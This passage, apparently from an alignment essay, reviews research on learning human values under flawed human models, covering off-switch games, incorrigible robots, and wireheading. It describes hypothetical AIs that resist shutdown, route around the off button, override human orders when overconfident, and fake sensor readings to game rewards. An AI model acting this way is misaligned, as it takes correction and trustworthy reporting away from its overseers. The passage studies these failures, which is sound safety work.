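The available data also makes people's plans harder to see. Much of it is snapshots of many different people, and the services that track one person for years mostly record what she does online. They may record a student reading course notes but not the exam she was studying for.

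Letting the system learn how noisy people are doesn't repair a false assumption. In the example of Alice's procrastination, the model without hyperbolic discounting also estimated the amount of noise. When she finally did the task, the model could explain the nine days of evidence only as very noisy behavior, so its estimate of how much she cared returned almost to where it had started.

### Protecting the world model from the human model

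Statisticians often have to combine a part of a model that they trust with a part that they don't. Liu, Bayarri and Berger (2009), in *Modularization in Bayesian Analysis*, and Plummer (2015), in *Cuts in Bayesian Graphical Models*, discuss a method for this, which is to "cut" the flow of information from the distrusted part to the trusted one. Let F stand for facts about the world, Z for the data that bears on those facts directly and Y for what the person does:

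ordinary update: pr(F given Z, Y) × pr(R given F, Y)

cut update: pr(F given Z) × pr(R given F, Y)

In the ordinary update, her behavior affects the machine's beliefs about both the facts and her values, but after the cut it affects only the beliefs about her values.

The closed cafe shows what the cut protects. Suppose an online listing leads the machine to put 80% on the cafe being closed. It also puts 90% on the woman wanting coffee and 10% on her wanting a walk. She would go for coffee only if she believed the cafe was open, but she would walk that way regardless. Q assumes that she knows whether the cafe is open. In fact she has no idea, and she sets out, as she would have whether it was open or closed.

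| | Probability that the cafe is open | Probability that she wants a walk |
|---|---|---|
| Before she sets out | 20% | 10% |
| Ordinary update with the false Q | 71% | 36% |
| Cut update with the false Q | 20% | 82% |
| Update that allows for her ignorance | 20% | 10% |

In the ordinary update, the false assumption about her knowledge corrupts the machine's beliefs about opening hours. The cut prevents that, but it makes the inference about her values much worse, because all of the error then falls on that inference. So cutting is a reason to keep P and Q separate if the aim is to preserve an accurate P, which can still show that Q is wrong. It doesn't repair Q, and the heroin example showed the danger of then planning with the two together. Plummer also warns that a common computational shortcut for cutting can give answers that depend on the software's sampling method.

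### The off-switch game

If more data does not correct the machine, a person might. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot has reason to let a person correct it. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, is unknown. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (for a value of 0), or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

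With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. She will stop the action exactly when stopping it is an improvement, so her decision is free information. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise:

acting at once = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

waiting for a flawless human = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

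waiting for a human who errs 20% of the time = 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−1) = 0.70

In this example, the action is bad 10% of the time, so deferring is better only if the human errs less often than that. If Q assumes she never errs and P correctly predicts that she errs 20% of the time, the robot defers to her under Q but overrides her once Q is corrected.

Acting at once would be fine if the 0.9 were right, but the robot's confidence in the action also comes from interpreting her behavior, and a false Q can inflate it. If the action is actually good only half the time, acting at once is worth 0, while waiting for her, with the same error rate, is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A robot that estimates her error rate accurately but overestimates its own plan therefore overrides her when it should listen.

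The canteen machine ends up not asking her, even though it never separately estimates her error rate. After 10,000 lunches it is practically certain that cake is worth 0.85 more to her than salad. If it asks before serving cake, Q predicts that she will accept 70% of the time and decline by mistake 30% of the time. Asking scores 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.59 and serving without asking scores 0.85, so it serves the cake. It would interpret any objection from her as a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes more generally how a robot has less incentive to defer to a person when it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational.

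Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the balance. They assume that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the human is Boltzmann-rational:

incentive to wait = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope is how quickly the human's probability of approving rises as the action becomes more valuable. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if interruptions were random. Waiting is attractive when the robot is uncertain and the human is responsive. The paper's example of a case where the robot should not wait is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, because the car is fairly sure of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

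Designers might respond by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty is accurate, which a false Q prevents.

### Robots that interpret orders

The basic off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to learn from the orders it receives. In each round, a human orders an action and the robot decides whether to comply. If its models are right, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the human's values does at least as well as one that always obeys. The optimal robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Less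 rational people gain more from such a robot in the long run, although it takes longer to learn what they want.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot false models. A wrong β was harmless for a robot that used no prior and simply chose the values that made the orders most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and the values, so a robot that assumes twice the true β infers values half as large and still ranks the actions the same way. If the robot also uses a prior, a wrong β can change the ranking, because β determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

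This protection applies only when the robot is wrong about the amount of noise. In the canteen, a robot that assumes β = 5 infers a gap of 0.17 instead of 0.85, but the gap still favors cake. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not really noisily rational and call for work on other models.

They also varied the features, the properties of an action that the robot thinks the human might care about. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient and still learned to outperform blind obedience. A robot that lacked features the human cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had followed every order. They conclude that designers should err toward giving the robot too many features.

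The paper's method for detecting missing features starts with a period of obedience, which lasted ten orders in the experiment. For each order, the robot estimates the person's values from that order alone and checks whether it would have complied. With the right features it nearly always would, so frequent failures suggest that something is missing, and the robot then keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they were not. But the test would not catch the canteen error. Whether the order is for cake or salad, some value gap makes it the best choice, so the robot would comply with every order and pass.

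### Errors that correction cannot reach

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how one programming error can make human orders useless. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's code makes it compute the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it infers about θ. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, this loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can't offset that loss, and the expected value is negative whatever strategy the human uses.

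Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty robot computes that continuing is better than stopping. Carey explains that the theorems about deference do not apply because they assume the robot has the correct posterior, while this robot's posterior is wrong and will not converge to the truth. In Carey's example, the error is in the reward function, not the human model, but he notes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble. A false Q causes a similar problem because the machine uses it to interpret every correction.

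Hardcoding the robot to obey the shutdown command restores an expected value of 0.9. The human orders the safe action, which a working robot takes, and shuts down any robot that disobeys. This works until the robot finds a route that avoids the states where the human can press the button. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. Another fix gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing, but its behavior then depends on whether avoiding the button slightly raises or lowers its expected reward.

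Carey also constructs a case in which Milli and colleagues' test fails. Suppose a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one, represents both as a single action and always performs the bad version. The human keeps ordering the good one. The robot's predictions of her orders look perfect, so it passes the test and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, simple module that engineers can verify separately, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. This goal is more modest and achievable than a correct Q, but the module only stops the robot, without giving it information about what the human wanted.

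### Deference that runs out

Even a machine that defers at first may stop once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this argument using an AI that considers three utility functions possible and believes that people know which is right. The AI begins to pursue one, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that one of the other two must be right. It would now rather shut down than pursue a compromise between those two if people would do better on their own than the compromise would. In a made-up example, the compromise might be worth 0.4 and the human result 0.6.

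But the AI can instead avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself, for a value close to 1. An AI that foresees this will resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

The obvious repair, making the AI believe that it cannot learn the right utility function from people, removes its reason to defer to them. It was willing to shut down only because it believed that human behavior tracks that function, which would also let it learn the function by watching people. If no observation could resolve its uncertainty, the AI would average over the possible utility functions and act as though it had a single fixed goal.

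How much this matters depends on which values the AI would end up learning. If it would learn people's real values, its refusal to shut down does little harm, and Arbital accepts that designers could then simply let it improve itself. The argument has force when the AI would learn the wrong values, as the canteen machine does. Uncertainty keeps the AI open to correction, but under a false Q it becomes more certain of the wrong answer. Arbital suggests that a solution would need an AI that treats an attempted shutdown as evidence that its reasoning will go wrong even after it has taken the attempt into account, a belief that ordinary Bayesian updating does not produce.

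### When the human and the machine know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI can have reason to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows which of two versions of the operating system she has, and the AI knows which of two kinds of code it has obtained. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

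| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair does better, averaging 7/4, if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code. So an AI that falsely believes the human can see the code as well as it can would always ask, and the pair's average payoff would be 3/4 lower.

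Giving the human more information does not reliably make the AI defer to her. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, under the best plan the AI asks about one kind of code and runs the other without asking, which raises the average payoff to 4/3. Because the AI asks about only one kind, she can also infer from the question which kind it has. Garber and colleagues found that letting the AI send her more messages can likewise make it ask less often. Their results assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round.

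In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) considers a robot that incurs a penalty for asking its operator for approval. The warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to fail, so lifting an item at high speed would have a payoff of −840. Its operator cannot see the sensor readings. She assigns a 30% probability to a hazard and values a safe lift at +430, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve the lift if asked. The robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking subtracts 100 from the payoff. It expects her to approve anyway, so it lifts the item without asking, and the stack falls.

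The operator reasons correctly here, given that she treats the robot's question as if it carried no information. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she would stop the lift. In Tong's example, that arrangement is worth an average of 96 more per round than never asking. Tong identifies two ways the pair can reach it over repeated rounds. The operator can learn from the outcomes she observes, or the robot can ask even though she will not intervene this time, so that its question changes what she does in the next round.

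## How accurate must a fixed human model be?

Any Q that a designer fixes will be false to some degree. The error in the canteen machine's Q was large, but a designer might hope that small errors in Q lead only to small errors in R. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward function, but may be practically insurmountable if a slight error can ruin the inference.

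### Errors that leave the answer intact

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares a person's real planner, g, with f, the planner the machine assumes. The machine is given her whole policy, g(R), as if it had unlimited data, where R is her real reward function. It then picks a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under f, so that f(R′) = g(R). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R′ is close enough to R. The definition also requires that f give a close enough answer when people do follow f, and that f be able to produce every policy that g produces, so that the machine never encounters behavior that f rules out.

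"Close enough" can mean that R′ and R have the same best policies. A stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy is unavailable and the machine has to choose among worse ones.

The paper applies both standards to optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Under maximum causal entropy, a person maximizes her reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number α, for behaving randomly. For a single choice, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α. Over several steps the two models differ, because the bonus also favors actions that keep many later options open.

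| Assumed model | The learned reward has the right best policies if | It ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | the model is exactly right | no guarantee, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | she takes every action sometimes and her best actions most often | only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple condition known | only α is wrong |

By the looser standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates a fair amount of error. If a canteen customer prefers salad and takes it at 55% of lunches, the machine will still conclude that salad is best for her, however her choices deviate from the exponential formula. The woman who prefers salad but takes it at only 30% of lunches does not meet the condition. Even the stricter standard allows a person's β to vary with the stakes, as it would for someone who chooses more carefully when the outcome matters more.

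### Small errors with large effects

Both standards give a yes or a no, so they can't distinguish a slightly wrong reward function from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace them with a distance between 0 and 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies the same way and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs are close to 0.5, meaning that their rankings are almost unrelated. A machine that optimizes the wrong function can lose at most a constant multiple of this distance, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

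They use this measure to show that the reward learned with the Boltzmann model is within a distance ε of the truth exactly when the person behaves just like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward function is within ε of hers. The woman in the canteen behaves just like a Boltzmann-rational cake lover, whose reward function is at distance 1 from hers.

A designer will rarely know that much about g. Suppose the designer knows only that people's behavior is always very close to what Q predicts. Skalse and Abate prove that, however close the behavior is, this guarantees only that the distance is at most 1, its maximum. Their result holds for any model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models.

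For example, if cake is worth 10.01 to the grocery shopper and fruit is worth 10, then at β = 1 she picks cake 50.25% of the time. If the values are swapped, she picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in Q is therefore enough to make one ranking look like its opposite.

But this shopper barely cares which option she gets, and the distance doesn't show that because it is divided by the stakes. If the designer knew that one option was worth at least 0.5 more to her than the other, Q would predict that she chooses the better one at least 62% of the time, and an error of less than 12 percentage points could not reverse the ranking. So in a choice between two options, the theorem is worrying mainly when the person is nearly indifferent.

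Errors in the discount factor are harder to dismiss. The discount factor is the number, below one, by which a person multiplies a reward's value for each step she has to wait for it. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate found that any error in it removes the guarantee of exactly the right best policies, but they supposed that a nearly correct value would give similar ones. The 2024 paper shows that this is not guaranteed. However small the error, no standard model guarantees a distance below 0.5. The same is true of errors in the assumed dynamics, the rule for how actions lead to new situations.

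The proof works by moving reward between earlier and later steps. Suppose a woman can go straight home, which is worth 0, or go by way of the gym. Arriving at the gym is worth −8 to her and leaving it is worth 9. With a discount factor of 0.90, the detour is worth −8 + 0.90 × 9 = 0.1, so she goes slightly more often than not. The machine assumes 0.91. Her behavior tells it only that

arrival reward + 0.91 × departure reward = 0.1

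One solution is a reward of −90.9 for arriving and 100 for leaving. With her real discount factor, those rewards make the detour worth −0.9, so a machine that learned them and then corrected its discount factor would steer her away from the gym.

A machine that kept the wrong discount factor and planned in the same setting would value the detour at 0.1 and send her to the gym, which is what she would usually choose. The error does damage when the machine uses R with a different discount factor or in a new setting, and these uses are a large part of the reason for learning R.

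Skalse and Abate illustrate an error about dynamics with a walker on a slippery grid. When she tries to step right, she moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behavior. On firm ground, where she would always move straight, the first rewards stepping right and the second penalizes it. A machine that wrongly assumes firm ground can't tell from her steps which reward function she has.

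These are worst cases, and a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the results, as long as the true one stays in the set. In the gym example, if the set included only functions whose individual rewards never exceed 10, the error of 0.01 could shift the value of the detour by at most 0.1, too little to make it negative.

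### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they too start with a bad case. Their machine picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable. They show that when actions vary continuously, like the force on a joystick, for any data set there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to Q as one likes and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data, but whose reward the machine gets wrong. The squared distance between the inferred and true parameters is more than half the largest possible.

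In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward parameter determines whether she prefers low or high numbers. Suppose the machine sees her pick 0.95 and infers that she likes high numbers. In fact she likes low ones, but has a quirk that makes numbers in a tiny interval around 0.95 a billion times more likely than Q predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, she still rarely picks a number in it, so her overall behavior is almost what Q predicts. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that the machine happened to see.

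They then rule out such quirks with two assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises can't become attractive again as it rises further. Under these assumptions,

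expected squared error in R ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between her behavior and Q

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure from the canteen example, averaged over the situations she gets into. Because the left side is a squared error, halving the bound on the error in R requires a Q with a quarter of the divergence.

The bound can hold even when the machine gets a preference backwards. Suppose salad is really worth 0.5 more to the woman in the canteen. The divergence is 0.21 and c is at most 0.21, so the bound on the squared error is at least about 2. The actual squared error is (0.85 + 0.5)², or about 1.8, which is within the bound. To guarantee the right sign, the bound would have to be below 0.25, which requires a divergence below about 0.03.

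Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for people who have a wrong discount factor or false beliefs about the dynamics. The divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of the mistake, but the constant of proportionality can be large. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula gives a bound of 4.4, about twenty times the divergence in the canteen.

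Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have many best-fitting reward functions, that log-concavity is an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine, and that ordinary distance between rewards is a poor guide to whether optimizing one is safe. The first objection explains much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. The gym example needs a family of reward functions that explain the same behavior, and Hong and colleagues assume that no such family exists. They state this assumption openly and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

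Their experiments test whether the error stays in proportion for more natural biases. In three small grid worlds, simulated people headed either for a distant goal of unknown value or for a nearer stop worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. Some underestimated that chance, and others undervalued the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, where the machine had to infer where the landing pad was, some simulated players misjudged the engines and others had not finished learning to play. In every case, a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred reward. However, each simulated learner had a fixed skill level. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that several earlier methods for handling human suboptimality also assume a policy that does not change over time.

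Ten real people also played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then moved Q step by step from near-optimal play toward this policy. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as Q got closer. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The unknown reward was a single number, and each step moved Q directly toward an accurate model of the players, which a designer can't do without already knowing that model.

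### People who act and people who teach

When a designer must choose between two simple models, either of which might be wrong, it helps to know which mistake does less harm. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare the two mistakes for people who know that a robot is learning from them. A literal person just pursues her goal, while a pedagogic person chooses actions to teach the robot what that goal is.

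In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees someone take the pavement. The probability that grass is forbidden rises to 2/3 if the robot assumes she is literal, and to 1 if it assumes she is teaching. If she is in fact literal and just happened to choose the pavement, a robot that assumes she is teaching will be certain that grass is forbidden when it may be allowed.

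Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff:

teaching person, pedagogic robot ≥ teaching person, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, pedagogic robot

A pedagogic robot is one that assumes the person is teaching. The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a person who teaches. The second holds because teaching, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as acting literally does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So taking a teacher literally is never worse than looking for lessons in the behavior of someone who isn't giving any. The proof assumes that the person's teaching helps a literal robot.

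They tested this on data from sixty people who had moved through a grid with three colors of tile, each either safe or costly. As the theory predicted, a pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than a literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with the people who were trying to teach, which the theory did not predict, though this difference was not significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. When they simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still above the literal robot's, so the real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

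The pedagogic model was nevertheless better at predicting what the teachers did. Milli and Dragan conclude that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring what lies behind it. They prove this with a small example, illustrated here with a shopper. On three evenings she wants something sweet, and buys cake twice and a fruit tart once. On six evenings she wants fruit, and buys a tart twice and fruit four times. Model A has exactly these frequencies. Model B has the same frequencies for the sweet evenings, but wrongly makes her twice as likely to buy a tart as fruit when she wants fruit. Model A gives her purchases four times the probability that B does. But when each model is used to infer her wants from her purchases, starting from even odds, A gives the true answers a combined probability of 0.125 and B gives them 0.148.

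Model B does better here only because its error offsets an error in the prior. The prior assumes even odds, but she wants fruit on two evenings out of three. With the right prior, A scores 0.148 and B scores 0.128. The example shows that a designer who improves Q without correcting a bad prior can make the inference worse, but it isn't evidence against accurate models in general.

### Options the person never saw

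Q also includes a list of the options that the person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies errors in this list. In the paper's example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper notices only the expensive one with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that thinks she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. At β = 1, if the robot starts at even odds and the packs differ in value by 1, its probability that she prefers the expensive pack rises to 73% when it should stay at 50%.

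They ran simulations in four grid worlds, giving the person and the robot different lists of possible routes. The table shows the average regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot with the right list. A negative number means the error helped.

| The robot's list of her options | Her real options included the best route | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | 0.04 | (cannot arise) |
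| Adds some | −0.04 | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors caused no regret. The large figure comes from a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. They happen when the route she picked is the worst on the robot's list. The robot then concludes that she wants whatever makes that route bad, such as a long walk through lava.

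The first two figures in the middle column mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If she would choose the same thing from either list, swapping her list with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret. When both arrangements are equally likely, the errors average out to zero.

They suggest giving the robot a list of options that is too long rather than too short. If the list contains all of the person's real options, and she had more than one, it includes something worse than what she picked, so the robot can't conclude the exact opposite of what she prefers. The peanut shopper is an exception because she noticed only one pack. An overly long list can also do harm when a bias narrows what people consider. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed she had also rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether.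 It learned a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666.

### Irrational behavior can be more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a robot can often learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, if it knows how the person is irrational. A rational planner values each situation by its best available action, counting the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control over chance events. In small random environments with enough data, a robot that knew the person's bias learned more from seven of the eight kinds, at some setting of each, than from rational behavior. The exception was a bias based on how people weigh gains against losses.

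Optimal behavior can be the same for many different reward functions. A rational shopper always buys cake, whether she values it above fruit by 1, 2 or 3. A Boltzmann-rational shopper with β = 1 buys it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so with enough purchases, the frequency of her mistakes shows how much more she values cake. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems optimal choices carry no information about the reward, while Boltzmann choices identify it completely.

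They found the same effect in simulated driving. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars no matter how much she valued speed. One who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she valued speed enough. The robot considered four possible reward functions and started by giving the true one a probability of 25%. That probability typically rose to 50% after the robot watched the short-sighted driver, but stayed at 25% after it watched the far-sighted one.

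This advantage depends on a correct Q. When the robot wrongly treated these people as Boltzmann-rational, it could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its prior. A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid that. A robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did a robot that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness. All of the people were simulated, so the results don't show which biases a designer should expect in real people.

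### Choosing a model that will be wrong

A designer therefore cannot set a general accuracy target for Q. A β that is ten times too high leaves the ranking of policies intact in theory, while an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can remove every useful guarantee. It makes more sense to compare candidate models by what an AI using each one would infer when people deviate from it in likely ways. By that test, Boltzmann rationality is a better default than strict optimality, but it is a bad one wherever people regularly choose what is worse for them.

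Adding a known bias to Q should help in those cases, but the evidence from real people is mixed. A more realistic model did better in the landing game, while in the tile experiment a simpler model did better than a detailed one that predicted people well. The detailed model assumed that everyone was teaching in the same way. A designer who adds a bias to Q should probably let its strength vary between people and check the inferred rewards in a task where the true rewards are known.

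The designer can also change what the machine observes. Skalse and Abate showed that, even if Q is right, behavior in one environment is not enough to guarantee that the inferred reward function works under different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity. The paper's own method, which chooses the environments for the demonstrations, needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives tested, and the error in the resulting behavior shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper assumes that rewards are bounded and depend linearly on known features, a kind of restriction that can rule out the extreme solutions in the gym example.

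Their main guarantee is for a person who follows the assumed model exactly. For anyone else, they add an error term proportional to how suboptimal that person is. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly splits the error in a reward learned from comparisons into a statistical part and a part caused by the machine's inaccurate model of its environment. More comparisons do not reduce the second part.

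## Can the disagreement be used as a warning?

A designer who cannot make Q accurate might still have the machine check it against P. In the heroin example, the chance of a yes after a dose was 100% under P but 44% under Q, and the machine did harm because it exploited that gap. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an agent that may take only actions after which two such models agree.

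### An agent that keeps its models consistent

Everitt and Hutter wanted to solve the problem of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing the task the signal is supposed to measure. A chess program that earns 1 for a win might reprogram its sensor to report 1. Their agent treats the signal as evidence about the values of the person it works for, and it has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B predicts which state s an action will lead to and what evidence e the agent will then see. C consists of a prior over reward functions and a rule for what evidence each would produce. B corresponds to P, and C to Q.

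C also implies a prediction about the evidence, which is the same average that Taylor used to test for inconsistency:

C(e given s) = Σ C(R) × C(e given s, R), where the sum runs over every R

Without a further rule, this agent follows Taylor's mixed rule, predicting the evidence with B and interpreting it with C. Everitt and Hutter prove that it then does no better than an ordinary reinforcement learner, which chases the highest sensor reading. Their remedy is to allow an action only if it preserves consistency. For every state s that the action might lead to, and every piece of evidence e, it must be true that

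B(e given s) = C(e given s)

Under this condition, the agent cannot expect its beliefs about values to move in any particular direction. The proof averages the posterior over the evidence that B predicts:

expected posterior on R = Σ B(e given s) × C(R given s, e)

= Σ C(e given s) × C(R) × C(e given s, R) / C(e given s)

= C(R) × Σ C(e given s, R) = C(R)

In the second line, we replace B with C, as the condition allows, and write out Bayes' rule. In the third line, C(e given s) cancels, and the probabilities of all possible evidence under R sum to one.

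This is conservation of expected evidence, applied to values. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to open the fridge should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. They take the principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which argues that agents that learn their values have a motive to manipulate the learning.

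The no-wireheading theorem follows directly. For any allowed action a,

value(a) = Σ B(s given a) × C(R) × R(s), where the sum runs over every s and R

The evidence has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by altering it.

A designer could program this formula in directly, but an agent that always maximized its current average would have a reason to avoid learning. An article on Arbital describes a delivery robot that is 60% confident a customer wants a package at home. The robot maximizes the reward function it currently considers best, so it takes an inefficient detour around the restaurant where she is having lunch to keep her from seeing it and sending it to her office. Everitt and Hutter's agent instead scores outcomes by what it will believe after seeing the evidence. The simpler formula holds for that agent only because of the restriction on its actions.

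In their chess example, the agent can either lose or reach a neutral position, and it can set its sensor to report anything. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the true reward function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another, under which losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses and makes its sensor report 1, it becomes certain of the second function, because only that function would produce a 1 after a loss. It then values the loss at 1, so without the restriction it loses on purpose and fakes the evidence that losing is good.

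The restriction rules this out, because B gives a probability of 1 to the faked reading and C gives it 1/3. The agent may still lose with an honest sensor, but the value of that is

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

This is below 0, so it chooses the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter describe this as trying to win, although the example has no winning position.

They also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings (accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3). The agents could go to any state, and there were ten possible reward functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The restricted agent first worked out C from B's predictions in two states known to be free of tampering. In most versions of the experiment, only actions that led to accurate sensors then passed the test.

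The method doesn't require designers to list which actions count as tampering, or to find out from inside a neural network whether the agent has altered its sensors. But it assumes that B and C agree whenever nobody has tampered, and that at least one action passes the test. The experiment met the first assumption almost by construction, since each reward function determined exactly what an accurate sensor would report.

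### When Q is wrong about ordinary behavior

Everitt and Hutter expect their method to extend to inverse reinforcement learning. The evidence would be a person's action, and C(e given s, R) would be Q, the probability that someone with reward function R takes that action. The first assumption then requires Q, averaged over the machine's prior, to predict correctly what people do when nobody has manipulated them.

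In the heroin example, Q predicts that the person will say yes 44% of the time, whether or not the machine gives her a dose. Suppose P predicts that without the drug she would say yes 30% of the time, and that some mild pressure would raise this to 44%.

| What the machine does | Yes under P | Yes under Q | Average later probability that she likes heroin | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
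| Gives her a dose | 100% | 44% | 73% | No |
| Leaves her alone | 30% | 44% | 32% | No |
| Presses her for a yes | 44% | 44% | 40% | Yes |

The rule blocks the dose, as it should, but it also blocks leaving her alone. If those were the only options, the machine would have no permitted action. The last row is more troubling because the rule lets the machine influence her by exactly the amount that makes Q's false prediction come true.

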